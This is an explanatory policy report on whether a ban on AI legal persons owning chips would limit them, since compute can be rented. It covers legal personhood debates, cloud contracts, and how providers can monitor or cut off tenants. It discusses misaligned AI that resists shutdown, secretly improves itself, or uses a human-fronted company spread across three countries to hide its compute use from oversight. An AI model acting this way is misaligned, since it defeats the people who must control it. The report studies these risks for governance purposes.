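# Renting Cloud Compute Under a Ban on AI Systems Owning Chips

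## What would a ban on AI systems owning chips forbid?

A legal person is anything that a legal system allows to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own buildings, sign contracts and go to court separately from the people who work for them. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risk, traces the modern corporate version to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. AI systems are not legal persons today. Some legal scholars think the most advanced ones should be, at least in the limited sense of being able to make contracts, hold property and sue. In this report, an AI legal person is a system with that status.

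Anyone who grants AI systems legal personhood must decide what they may own. Advanced computer chips are an obvious concern, because AI systems run on them and developers use them to build new systems. A legislature could therefore impose an ownership ban, under which an AI legal person may not hold title to advanced AI chips or the data centres that house them. But nobody needs to own a chip to use it. Companies rent chips out by the hour, and a rented chip does the same arithmetic as a purchased one. US export controls have the same gap, since they restrict sales of advanced chips but leave renting open until a change due in November 2026.

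### Chips, compute and the cloud

An AI chip, such as the H100 designed by the American company Nvidia, is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. The processing power these chips supply is called compute, and its unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a job in total FLOP.

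AI systems use compute in two ways. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of software or a trade on a stock exchange, and continues for as long as anybody uses the model. The parameters are a file that is easy to copy, but each running copy occupies chips.

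Most chips of this kind sit in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power and cooling needed to run them. A cloud provider is a company that rents out the use of computers in its data centres to customers, called tenants. A tenant never touches the machines. It connects over the internet, loads its own program and data, and pays by the hour or for a lease of months or years. When the term ends, the provider rents the chips to somebody else.

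### Why give an AI property at all?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in their *Virginia Law Review* article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits for wrongful harm). They have in mind systems that match or outdo humans at most economically valuable work, pursue long-term plans, and are at least partly misaligned, meaning they have some goals that humans do not want.

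Under present law, an AI system whose goals only partly overlap with those of the company that built it would be that company's property. The company would have strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it, since a better-behaved replacement is worth more. A system able to plan would foresee this and have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their version, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore the better choice against both a peaceful opponent (5,000 rather than 3,000) and a hostile one (1,000 rather than nothing).

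The proposed remedy is small, ordinary trade rather than a grand peace treaty, because after a breach of the treaty there might be no court left in which to sue. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer and a seller face a smaller version of the same problem, since whoever performs first risks getting nothing back. Courts solve this by making the party that cheats pay damages. Each completed trade then leaves both parties with a gain, which the model sets at 3 units each, and they can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side's total gain exceeds the 5,000 units that a successful surprise attack would bring.

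Salib and Goldstein readily acknowledge that those figures are invented. The figures also leave out any discount for gains that arrive late, which would lengthen the count. A more serious weakness is that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with contract rights in place, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. Rights help only if each side comes to expect trade from the other, and the gains from trade last only while humans have something to sell. That depends partly on what stays scarce for the AI. On their account, a shortage of chips would leave room for trade, while a shortage of energy, which humans also need to live, could end it. The model gives a reason to think that trade could keep the peace, but it can't establish how probable that is.

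Property and tort rights support an AI's right to make contracts. If anyone could confiscate what an AI earned, its bargains would be worthless, and if anyone could destroy it at will, every offer it received would amount to a threat.

An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and humans currently own all the computers. In the paper's leading example of a typical bargain, an AI therefore agrees to design a new vaccine in exchange for some amount of compute to use as it likes, and it might repeat the trade to get more. No chip has to change hands, because the humans can supply the use of a machine for a time, as a cloud provider does. A ban on AI systems owning chips would therefore leave this bargain lawful, while a ban on renting would forbid it, along with much of the trade that is supposed to keep the two sides at peace.

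### Their worry about compute, and what they would do about it

Salib and Goldstein devote a full part of their article to an objection to their own proposal. The objection is that rights let their holders grow rich, and an AI could spend its money on data, computing power and other inputs to AI research to make itself more intelligent. It could also buy weapons or political influence.

How much this matters depends, on their account, on how powerful the AI already is. Humans can control a weak system whether or not it has rights. A system that could win a conflict with almost no losses, and had nothing to gain from trade, would ignore any rights it had. Rights raise the total risk if a moderately powerful system can use them to become so powerful that it has little to lose from conflict and nothing to gain from trade. In that case, the rights would keep the peace for a while but make the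 eventual war worse.

To block that path, they would deny AIs three rights that humans have in some form. The first is the right to improve themselves. A sudden jump in an AI's abilities could upset the balance that cooperation depends on, and humans who expected such a jump could hardly be trusted to keep honouring the AI's other rights. The second is the right to reproduce. Copying an AI is as easy as copying and pasting, so AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over, and copies that coordinated with one another might no longer need to trade with humans. The third is a comprehensive right to privacy, because an AI could develop new capabilities in secret, and rivals who cannot judge each other's strength are more likely to fight. They make no strong recommendation on voting and other political rights.

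Any rights granted to AI systems would also come with duties. An AI could have a duty not to raise its own capabilities without human oversight, and perhaps a duty not to get better at particular tasks humans still do best, so that it keeps a reason to hire them. Other duties would prohibit investing in weapons and political influence. To enforce these duties, regulators could require an AI to disclose information, log the tasks on which it uses compute, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of its operating weights, the parameters it runs on.

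Ordinary damages would be a poor penalty, since an AI that has secretly made itself more capable may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how useful the breach was to an AI seeking ungovernable power. They would also let courts bar offenders from some transactions, as a bar association disbars a dishonest lawyer. They believe such threats can work only on a party with something to lose, which is why they think rights must come before duties.

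The duties are only sketched, and a court might not detect an AI improving itself in time to punish it. They all concern what an AI does with its resources, and none forbids it to own a chip. The logging duty would apply in the same way to compute the AI rents and compute it owns.

### The law today, and a rule that nobody has written

No legislature appears to have enacted a ban on AI systems owning chips, and no scholar appears to have proposed one. This hypothetical rule is worth considering because it is the simplest answer to the fear that an AI would spend its wealth on computing power, and because there are familiar laws that limit what certain kinds of owners may hold.

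Under existing law, a ban on AI systems owning chips would forbid nothing new, because no AI system can own anything. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (1 September 2026), US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, though courts and lawmakers have yet to settle whether an AI is a product, a service or something else. Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, since then, Tennessee. Legislators have introduced bills of this kind in 12 states in all. These laws have little immediate effect, because they mainly stop judges from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative, and Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reported that no court had done so.

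Some of the newer bills, in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, would bar AI systems from owning property, among other things. A state with such a law would not need a separate rule on chips. A ban on owning chips makes sense only as an exception, where a legislature has already given AI systems a general power to own property. Legislatures seem far from granting that power. Brakel, who opposes granting it, cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control, and 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

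The closest thing in print to a ban on AI systems owning chips is two passing remarks in AI Frontiers. The first is that lawmakers worried about AI power could pass narrow prohibitions, such as on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, instead of blanket ones. The second is that a judge might bar a lawbreaking AI person from access to compute. A bar on access would also cover renting, and it would punish a particular offender, whereas an ownership ban would apply to every AI from the start.

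Kalantry notes that Idaho and Utah both took care to keep corporations as legal persons when they excluded AI. AI Frontiers points out that the exclusion laws leave open whether AI agents could run a corporation. In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill in 2026 that would create an "automated company", which pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation, according to the definition quoted in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. But CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, a July 2026 analysis, found that the bill requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage that its AI causes. A Senate committee held a hearing on the bill in June and adjourned without issuing a report, according to El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió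 la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*.

Under a law of that type, the legal person is the company, and the AI that runs it remains a tool. If the company bought ten thousand chips, an ownership ban that named only AI legal persons would not apply to it. The drafters would have to decide whether to extend the ban to companies that an AI manages, companies in which an AI holds shares, and long leases that end with an option to buy. On the narrow reading, which is the one to test first, the ban covers only legal title. An AI may not buy advanced chips, accept them as a gift or payment, or own the building that houses them, but it may still sign a contract to use them.

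### Four reasons to want such a ban

Whether the ban is worth having depends on its purpose. At least four purposes are plausible, and a rule could serve one of them well and do nothing for the others.

A legislature might want to stop an AI from building a stronger successor. This purpose has the firmest support in print. Salib and Goldstein say a wealthy AI would buy computing power for AI research, and they would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight. They write about an AI's own capabilities, and a successor is strictly a different system with different parameters. But their rule naturally extends to successors, because it would be nearly useless if an AI could still train a stronger replacement with the same goals.

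Another purpose is to stop an AI from multiplying its copies. Refusing AIs a right to reproduce is consistent with an argument Brakel makes mainly about votes and free speech. He argues that a company acts at the speed of the people who direct it, while anyone with an AI's parameters can make thousands or millions of near-identical copies overnight, all with essentially the same interests. Copies need hardware to run, as Salib and Goldstein observe when they discuss what would constrain an AI's labour, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can work. That limit depends on how many chips an AI can use, regardless of who owns them.

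The ban might also aim to limit an AI's wealth and bargaining power. AI Frontiers warns that a highly capable AI could use property and contracts to gain riches or political power at everyone else's expense, though a sufficiently powerful one might manage this without any legal status. Salib and Goldstein would restrict what an AI may spend its money on, but they want it to have money because fines and lawsuits don't work against a party that owns nothing. An AI that owned a large share of the world's advanced chips could also set terms for everyone who needed them, a power it would not get from renting the same number. This last argument appears in neither source and rests only on the ordinary economics of scarce goods.

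Finally, the ban might serve to keep humans able to switch the AI off. Brakel calls human control of AI systems the overriding concern of AI policy. Salib and Goldstein favour investment in some means of shutting down a dangerous AI, and they argue that an imperfect one would be enough, because even a fair chance of shutdown makes attacking humans less worthwhile for the AI. None of them connects this with ownership of chips. The connection is an inference: whoever owns the machines can presumably cut the power, while an AI that owned its data centre could keep people out. This purpose is also in tension with the rest of the proposal, in which an AI could sue anyone who destroyed it without cause. That right is compatible with letting a human switch the AI off in an emergency, under rules that both sides know in advance, but letting the owner of the chips do so at any time would bring back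 the threat that the right was meant to remove.

### Four imagined tenants

Suppose a country grants AI systems contract and property rights but bans them from owning chips, and four tenants rent compute there. The tenants and their numbers are invented to make the difference between owning and renting easier to judge.

The chips are of the same class as the H100, with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. Chips rarely reach their peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they average 40% of it, each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

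| Tenant | What it rents | Purpose | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1, an AI trader | 8 chips, open-ended | Running itself while it trades | About 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP a year |
| Tenant 2, an AI business | 2,000 chips for three years | Serving customers | About 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tenant 3, an AI developer | 10,000 chips for 90 days | Training a successor | About 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tenant 4, a company with human directors | 600 chips from each of three providers in three countries | Whatever the AI behind it wants | About 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, a third from each provider |

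Every one of them complies with the ban, because the cloud providers keep title to all the chips throughout.

Tenant 1 looks harmless. It is an AI legal person that trades for a living and spends part of its earnings on the inference that keeps it running. A rule that cut it off from rented chips would end its business and, in a practical sense, end the AI. But its eight chips also give a way to estimate how many copies larger tenants could run. If its model needs all eight, another eight will run a second copy. Tenant 2's 2,000 chips would run 250 copies, and Tenant 3's 10,000 would run 1,250, without either tenant training anything.

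Tenant 2 is like any firm that sells an AI service, except that the AI owns the business. Over its lease, it uses more than twice as much compute as Tenant 3, none of it for training. Anyone who looks for the dangerous tenant by the size of the bill will therefore find Tenant 2 first. Tenant 2 is the relevant case for the worry about AI wealth, since three years of steady trade is how an AI would lawfully grow rich.

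A legislature that feared a stronger successor would want to prevent what Tenant 3 does. Tenant 3 needs the chips for 90 days, then returns them and keeps the successor's parameters, which are all it wanted. If it had owned the chips, it could have used or sold them afterwards, but the successor would be the same.

On paper, Tenant 4 involves no AI legal person. A company with human directors signs the contracts and pays the bills, then lets an AI that appears in none of the documents use the chips. The company rents 600 chips from each of three providers in different countries, under different regulators, so each provider deals with an ordinary corporate customer renting a third of the real total. The ownership ban does not apply, because the company is not an AI and does not own the chips. If the ban were extended to rentals by AI legal persons, the directors could continue this arrangement,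 because their company is not an AI.

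## How much frontier AI runs on rented chips?

The four tenants are invented, but two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also mostly rent their chips from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). If developers of that size can rely on rented chips, an AI legal person probably could too, and an ownership ban would do little to limit it.

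A stronger claim is that most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, runs on rented chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) made an early, related claim that much frontier training was concentrated in the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It counted Google DeepMind, Google's own AI lab, among the users of those clouds. That suited the paper's question, which was where in the world the chips are, but Google owns both DeepMind and the chips, so a model can run in a cloud company's data centre without anyone renting the hardware.

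### Owners and renters

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a mixed fleet's peak speed. The figures below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which infers them from financial filings, analysts' estimates and disclosures of electrical power. The last column draws mainly on *AI Chip Owners*, a companion dataset.

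| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud providers, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
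| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, some of it jointly with investors |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.9 million, or 48%. The rented share would be 30% if every estimate were off by its full range in the direction that lowers the share, and 64% if every estimate were off in the direction that raises it. About half of the compute at these five developers was therefore rented at the end of 2025, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it was more or less than half.

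OpenAI's growth is the best documented of the five because only OpenAI has published its power capacity over time. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially for a stock-market listing, so less is known about its individual contracts.

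Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the contracts. Anthropic owes about $161.2 billion in rent on Google-designed chips that it leases for five years through the chipmaker Broadcom. It has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, $114.5 billion to Google by July 2033, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by May 2033, and it may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, a New York Times report from November, puts the Google commitment at $121.3 billion and reports that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts this year and to double that next year.

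Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totalled $900.9 billion in the 10 November version of its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of that is for computing, and $70.7 billion is due within a year of 30 September 2026. Cloud contracts usually last five years or less, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO* notes, but Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts ten and one of its data-centre leases lasts twenty. Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant quoted by Mint, thinks the Amazon contract will almost certainly be renegotiated long before it ends, so the later years are best read as intentions.

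The owners differ in ways the table doesn't show. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with products such as the systems that choose which adverts people see. Meta also splits its chips between its AI lab and its advertising and content feeds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has since acquired, was the only large company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute. It kept most of that compute in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

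There is much less evidence about Chinese developers. Epoch AI's estimates of who uses compute cover only American companies, and its ownership data treat Chinese buyers as a single group. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is one of the six large cloud providers that Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed, so it presumably trains on chips it owns, as Google does. DeepSeek has no public cloud business on that scale, and Epoch AI's data don't show whether it owns or rents its chips. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, though those companies can also rent compute abroad.

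### Moves in both directions

The largest single move since the end of 2025 has been from owning to renting. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Counting Colossus 1 alone as rented would raise the rented share in the December 2025 figures from 48% to 53%. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, the company with the most chips in the world. Meta began signing large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025.

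OpenAI and Anthropic were also adding compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and Epoch AI expected that to continue. So the rented share is probably above half by now, although xAI is expanding Colossus 2 and Google and Meta are still building.

Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute while developing rival models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its business from how it uses their machines. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, but Anthropic still leases the compute from them. The programme includes some purchase commitments, so Anthropic may end up owning some equipment.

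Anthropic leases chips through Broadcom under an arrangement that separates ownership from use. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The legal owner of the chips is therefore a financing company with no AI business of its own. Investors could set up a similar company for an AI legal person, which could then use the chips for most of their working lives without owning them.

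### The largest landlords

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself.

The estimate starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. The data miss some owners and count chips on delivery, which may be months before they start running. Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, so the 71% would not establish who legally owns the chips for the purposes of a ban.

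The 71% includes Meta, which has no cloud business and owned roughly 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The four companies that rent chips to others therefore owned about 60%, and much of that serves their own products. The five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's working AI compute, so an AI tenant has a large market to rent from besides the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved.

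### Why developers rent

Chips and data centres require a lot of money upfront. Muppidi and Huang point out that Google and Meta can pay for them out of profits or borrow on their long credit histories, while younger companies can't. An AI legal person would be even newer and have no credit history.

Renting is also faster. Some smaller cloud companies, several of them former cryptocurrency miners, already have land and a power supply. CoreWeave, one of the larger of these companies, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from newly delivered chips, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. A developer building a data center from scratch would wait much longer.

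Chip owners also risk their chips losing value. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year, so an owner's chips face cheaper competition every year. Forkast reports that in Anthropic's lease of Google chips, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the chips are worth less than planned. Anthropic still risks paying for capacity it doesn't need, because most of its contracts require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the machines. It also warns investors that some of its providers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if that financing becomes unavailable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

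The costs behind this choice can be estimated for Tenant 2, the AI business that rents 2,000 chips for three years. OpenAI's reported $16 billion paid for the use of about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 and 1.7 million at the end. If the number grew at a steady rate, the average was about 900,000, so OpenAI paid roughly $2 per chip per hour. Rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so $2.60 is a reasonable guess for now, though a small customer might pay more. At that price, renting 2,000 chips for three years (26,280 hours) costs $137 million.

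An owner would need data-centre space for the chips. Anthropic's twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts of data-centre space in Kentucky costs $19 billion, or $2.4 million per megawatt per year. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much as its chips, so 2,000 chips need about 2.8 megawatts. The other figures are assumptions: hardware at $45,000 per chip, including its share of servers, cabling and installation; interest at 8% a year on the full sum; and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

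| Cost over three years, 2,000 chips | Lease | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the chips | $137 million | – |
| Hardware | – | $90 million |
| Interest | – | $22 million |
| Data-centre space | – | $20 million |
| Electricity | – | $6 million |
| Total before resale | $137 million | $138 million |
| Resale after three years, at best | – | −$41 million |
| Net cost | $137 million | $97 million |

Renting and owning cost the same until the owner sells the chips. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, it buys 2.2 times as much after three years, so a used chip can then fetch at most about 45% of its original price, which accounts for the $41 million. If a much better chip has come out in the meantime, the owner may get almost nothing. The buyer also needs $90 million before the first customer arrives, while the tenant pays $3.8 million a month. The result is sensitive to the assumed hardware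 price, since every extra $10,000 per chip adds about $25 million to the cost of owning before resale.

So a ban on owning chips would cost Tenant 2 up to $40 million over three years, which would hurt a business but hardly stop it. The ban would inconvenience Tenant 3, which is training a successor, the least, because it would cost that tenant nothing. At the same hourly price, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $56 million, while buying them would cost $450 million. Anthropic says short-term compute usually costs more per unit, but Tenant 3 would still rent at double the price.

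### Training and inference

Developers use the same chips for training and inference. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic used most of the million Amazon chips in one project for inference, and switched some to training in the evening, when customer demand was lower. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use.

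The claim that frontier AI is trained on rented chips is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, false of Google and xAI, and mostly false of Meta. Together, the five companies rented about half of their total compute at the end of 2025 and probably rent somewhat more than half now. Google, Meta and xAI do not publish a comparable split between training and inference, so the rented share for training alone could be higher or lower.

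The claim is more likely to be true of inference, at least if it means that developers run their models on chips they don't own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own chips and sell access to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting this capacity would add about 25% to each lab's compute, all of it for inference. The share of the five developers' compute owned by others would then be 53% at the end of 2025, before the Colossus deal. Sales through the cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. An AI legal person could sell its work in the same way without owning or leasing chips.

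## What can an owner of chips do that a tenant cannot?

An AI legal person wants chips mainly for computation, which it can rent. An ownership ban therefore matters only if owning a chip brings other powers that a tenant lacks, and how many of these there are depends on the rental contract.

Ownership is a bundle of powers that people can split up and share. An owner of chips can keep them in its possession, shut everyone else out, decide what runs on them, sell them, and pledge them as security for a loan. The owner also never has to give them back, whereas a tenant's use ends with its contract.

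Few owners of chips hold every right that ownership can include. The cloud company CoreWeave owns its chips but is also a large tenant. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $34 billion of lease payments scheduled on contracts due to start by 2028. It has also borrowed more than $20 billion against its chips, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous digest of its filings. If CoreWeave stopped paying, those lenders could claim the chips.

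### From buying answers to leasing a data centre

The most limited arrangement is to pay for a model's output. The customer sends a question, gets an answer and has no control over the machine. An AI legal person could use somebody else's model this way, but it couldn't run itself, because the provider chooses which models to offer.

A tenant that rents by the hour decides what runs on the chips and has exclusive use of them while it pays, but it has no claim on them afterwards. Some terms are harsh enough that the provider can cut off access at will. CoreWeave can revoke customers' access to ARENA, an evaluation-only service, and suspend them at its sole discretion. Contracts for ordinary hourly use may be more generous.

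A customer who needs capacity for years usually reserves it. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, Meta can reserve a stated amount and type of compute for its exclusive use, but CoreWeave still owns the hardware. Meta may not rent out the service without written approval. CoreWeave may, at its sole discretion, temporarily suspend the service for emergency maintenance, to protect its network, or because a court or government demands it.

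In a dedicated cluster, the provider sets aside a group of linked machines for one tenant. OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to rent dedicated capacity worth up to $11.9 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). Two months later, it signed another contract for "bare metal", meaning the tenant's software runs on the machines with none of the provider's software in between. That contract removes most of CoreWeave's grounds for suspending the service.

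A customer can also buy machines and place them in someone else's building. It can then do everything an owner can except control access to the building and the electricity supply. An ownership ban would forbid an AI system from doing this, because it would hold title to the chips.

But the ban would not cover a similar arrangement in which an AI leases an entire data centre from one company and the chips from another, installs the chips and hires its own guards. The AI would possess the machines and keep everyone else out without owning the building or the chips. Anthropic already holds both kinds of lease, though it might not run any site this way.

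| Arrangement | Decides what runs | Shuts others out | Possesses the machines | Can sell or pledge them | Keeps them at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for output | No | No | No | No | No |
| Renting by the hour | Yes | While it pays | No | No | No |
| Reserving for years | Yes | For the term, but the provider can suspend it | No | No | No |
| Dedicated cluster | Yes | For the term, largely including the provider | No | No | Only with an option to buy |
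| Leasing both chips and building | Yes | For the term | Yes | No | Only with an option to buy |
| Own chips in a rented building | Yes | Yes, apart from the landlord | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row breaks the ban on its narrow reading, which covers title alone.

### The case that renting is safer

When the US Commerce Department asked whether its controls on chip sales should extend to rented chips, Heim and Egan (2023) answered in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that renting gives a government more control than selling does. They argued that a government can choose which country receives an exported chip but not where it goes next. It has little control over who uses the chip and none over what they use it for, and it cannot reverse its decision later. A cloud provider can refuse customers by country and check who they are. It can also see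 how much compute they use, because it bills them for it. It can restrict or end the service at any stage because it supplies computing power only from moment to moment.

This comparison is about chips in a foreign country, and its result depends more on the border than on ownership. If an AI legal person owned chips at home, a court could order the police to seize them, and the electricity company could cut the power. It would still be somewhat easier to cut off a tenant, because the provider already controls the machines and can act within minutes, without sending anyone to a building the owner may have locked. Heim and Egan also mention research into controls built into chips, which could further narrow the gap between owning and renting.

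*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles a cloud provider could play for a regulator, modelled on the duties of banks to check their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. As a securer, a provider protects its tenants' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who rented what. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether they use compute as they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access for those who break the rules.

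Heim and colleagues judged record keeping and enforcement against a whole account to be highly feasible. Providers already collect the data for billing, and they control the hardware and the software that grants access to it. Verification is harder. A provider can estimate how much compute a tenant has used from the chips' speed and the hours rented, and can infer the type of work from power consumption and traffic between machines. In one experiment, software trained on such signals distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But in most of this research, the experimenters ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. A real data centre is more varied, and Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A tenant can also disguise its work, though this usually slows the work.

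In 2024, a provider also could not shut down one particular model without looking at the tenant's code or data. It could close Tenant 2's account or take away some of its chips, but it couldn't shut down a single misbehaving copy of the AI and leave the other 249 running.

The government's powers were also more limited than the provider's. Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might later misuse, and the existing powers did not cover domestic developers. Providers have the technical means to cut off a tenant, but a regulator would need a law to make them do so.

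### What a large tenant can bargain away

Heim and Egan assume that the provider is free to act. CoreWeave has little freedom under the *Master Services Agreement* it signed with OpenAI in May 2025. It may suspend the service only for a law-enforcement order that expressly requires it, a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, an outage that both sides have agreed to, an event outside its control, or unpaid bills. When it suspends the service, it must tell OpenAI at once unless the law forbids this, and restore the service as soon as it can. If the cause is a law-enforcement order, it must also help OpenAI challenge the order.

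If OpenAI or its users use the machines unlawfully or breach CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave may not end the contract for that reason. Its sole remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of claims that other people bring against CoreWeave. CoreWeave may end the contract for other serious breaches that OpenAI fails to fix, and for bankruptcy. Even then, it must generally keep the machines running for a transition period, whose length the companies blacked out in the public copy.

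CoreWeave may look at OpenAI's data only when the law requires it to, and may otherwise gather only operating statistics, such as error rates and the share of capacity in use. From these it could roughly estimate how much compute OpenAI uses, but could hardly judge what OpenAI does with it.

The lease gave OpenAI nearly all the day-to-day control of the servers, but not the powers that come with owning them. CoreWeave keeps title, OpenAI may not rent the servers out, and neither side may transfer the contract without consent, except to an affiliated company or when the whole business is sold or merged. If the contract ends early, CoreWeave can sell the servers or offer them to another customer.

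This is a single contract with one of the largest tenants in the world, and CoreWeave kept much more discretion in its contract with Meta. So whether a provider can cut off a tenant on its own initiative depends on the contract. Under both contracts, the provider must obey a lawful order, so even a provider that has signed away its discretion can still cut off a tenant when the state tells it to.

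### Would a provider dare to use its power?

A provider with one dominant customer has good reason not to enforce anything against it. At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's revenue backlog, the contracted sales it had yet to deliver. By the end of the year, no customer had more than 35%, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, but the backlog had grown to $66.8 billion, so one customer could still have accounted for $23 billion. CoreWeave (2026) also listed financing backed by customer contracts among its main sources of funds, and its interest expense that quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income. Losing its largest tenant could leave it unable to pay its lenders.

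Tenants can also own part of their provider. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of the March 2025 deal. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with close financial ties both gain from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest closer outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules to keep the two independent. An ownership ban would need similar safeguards, because an AI legal person that could hold shares might buy control of its provider, and a ban only on holding title to chips would not prevent that.

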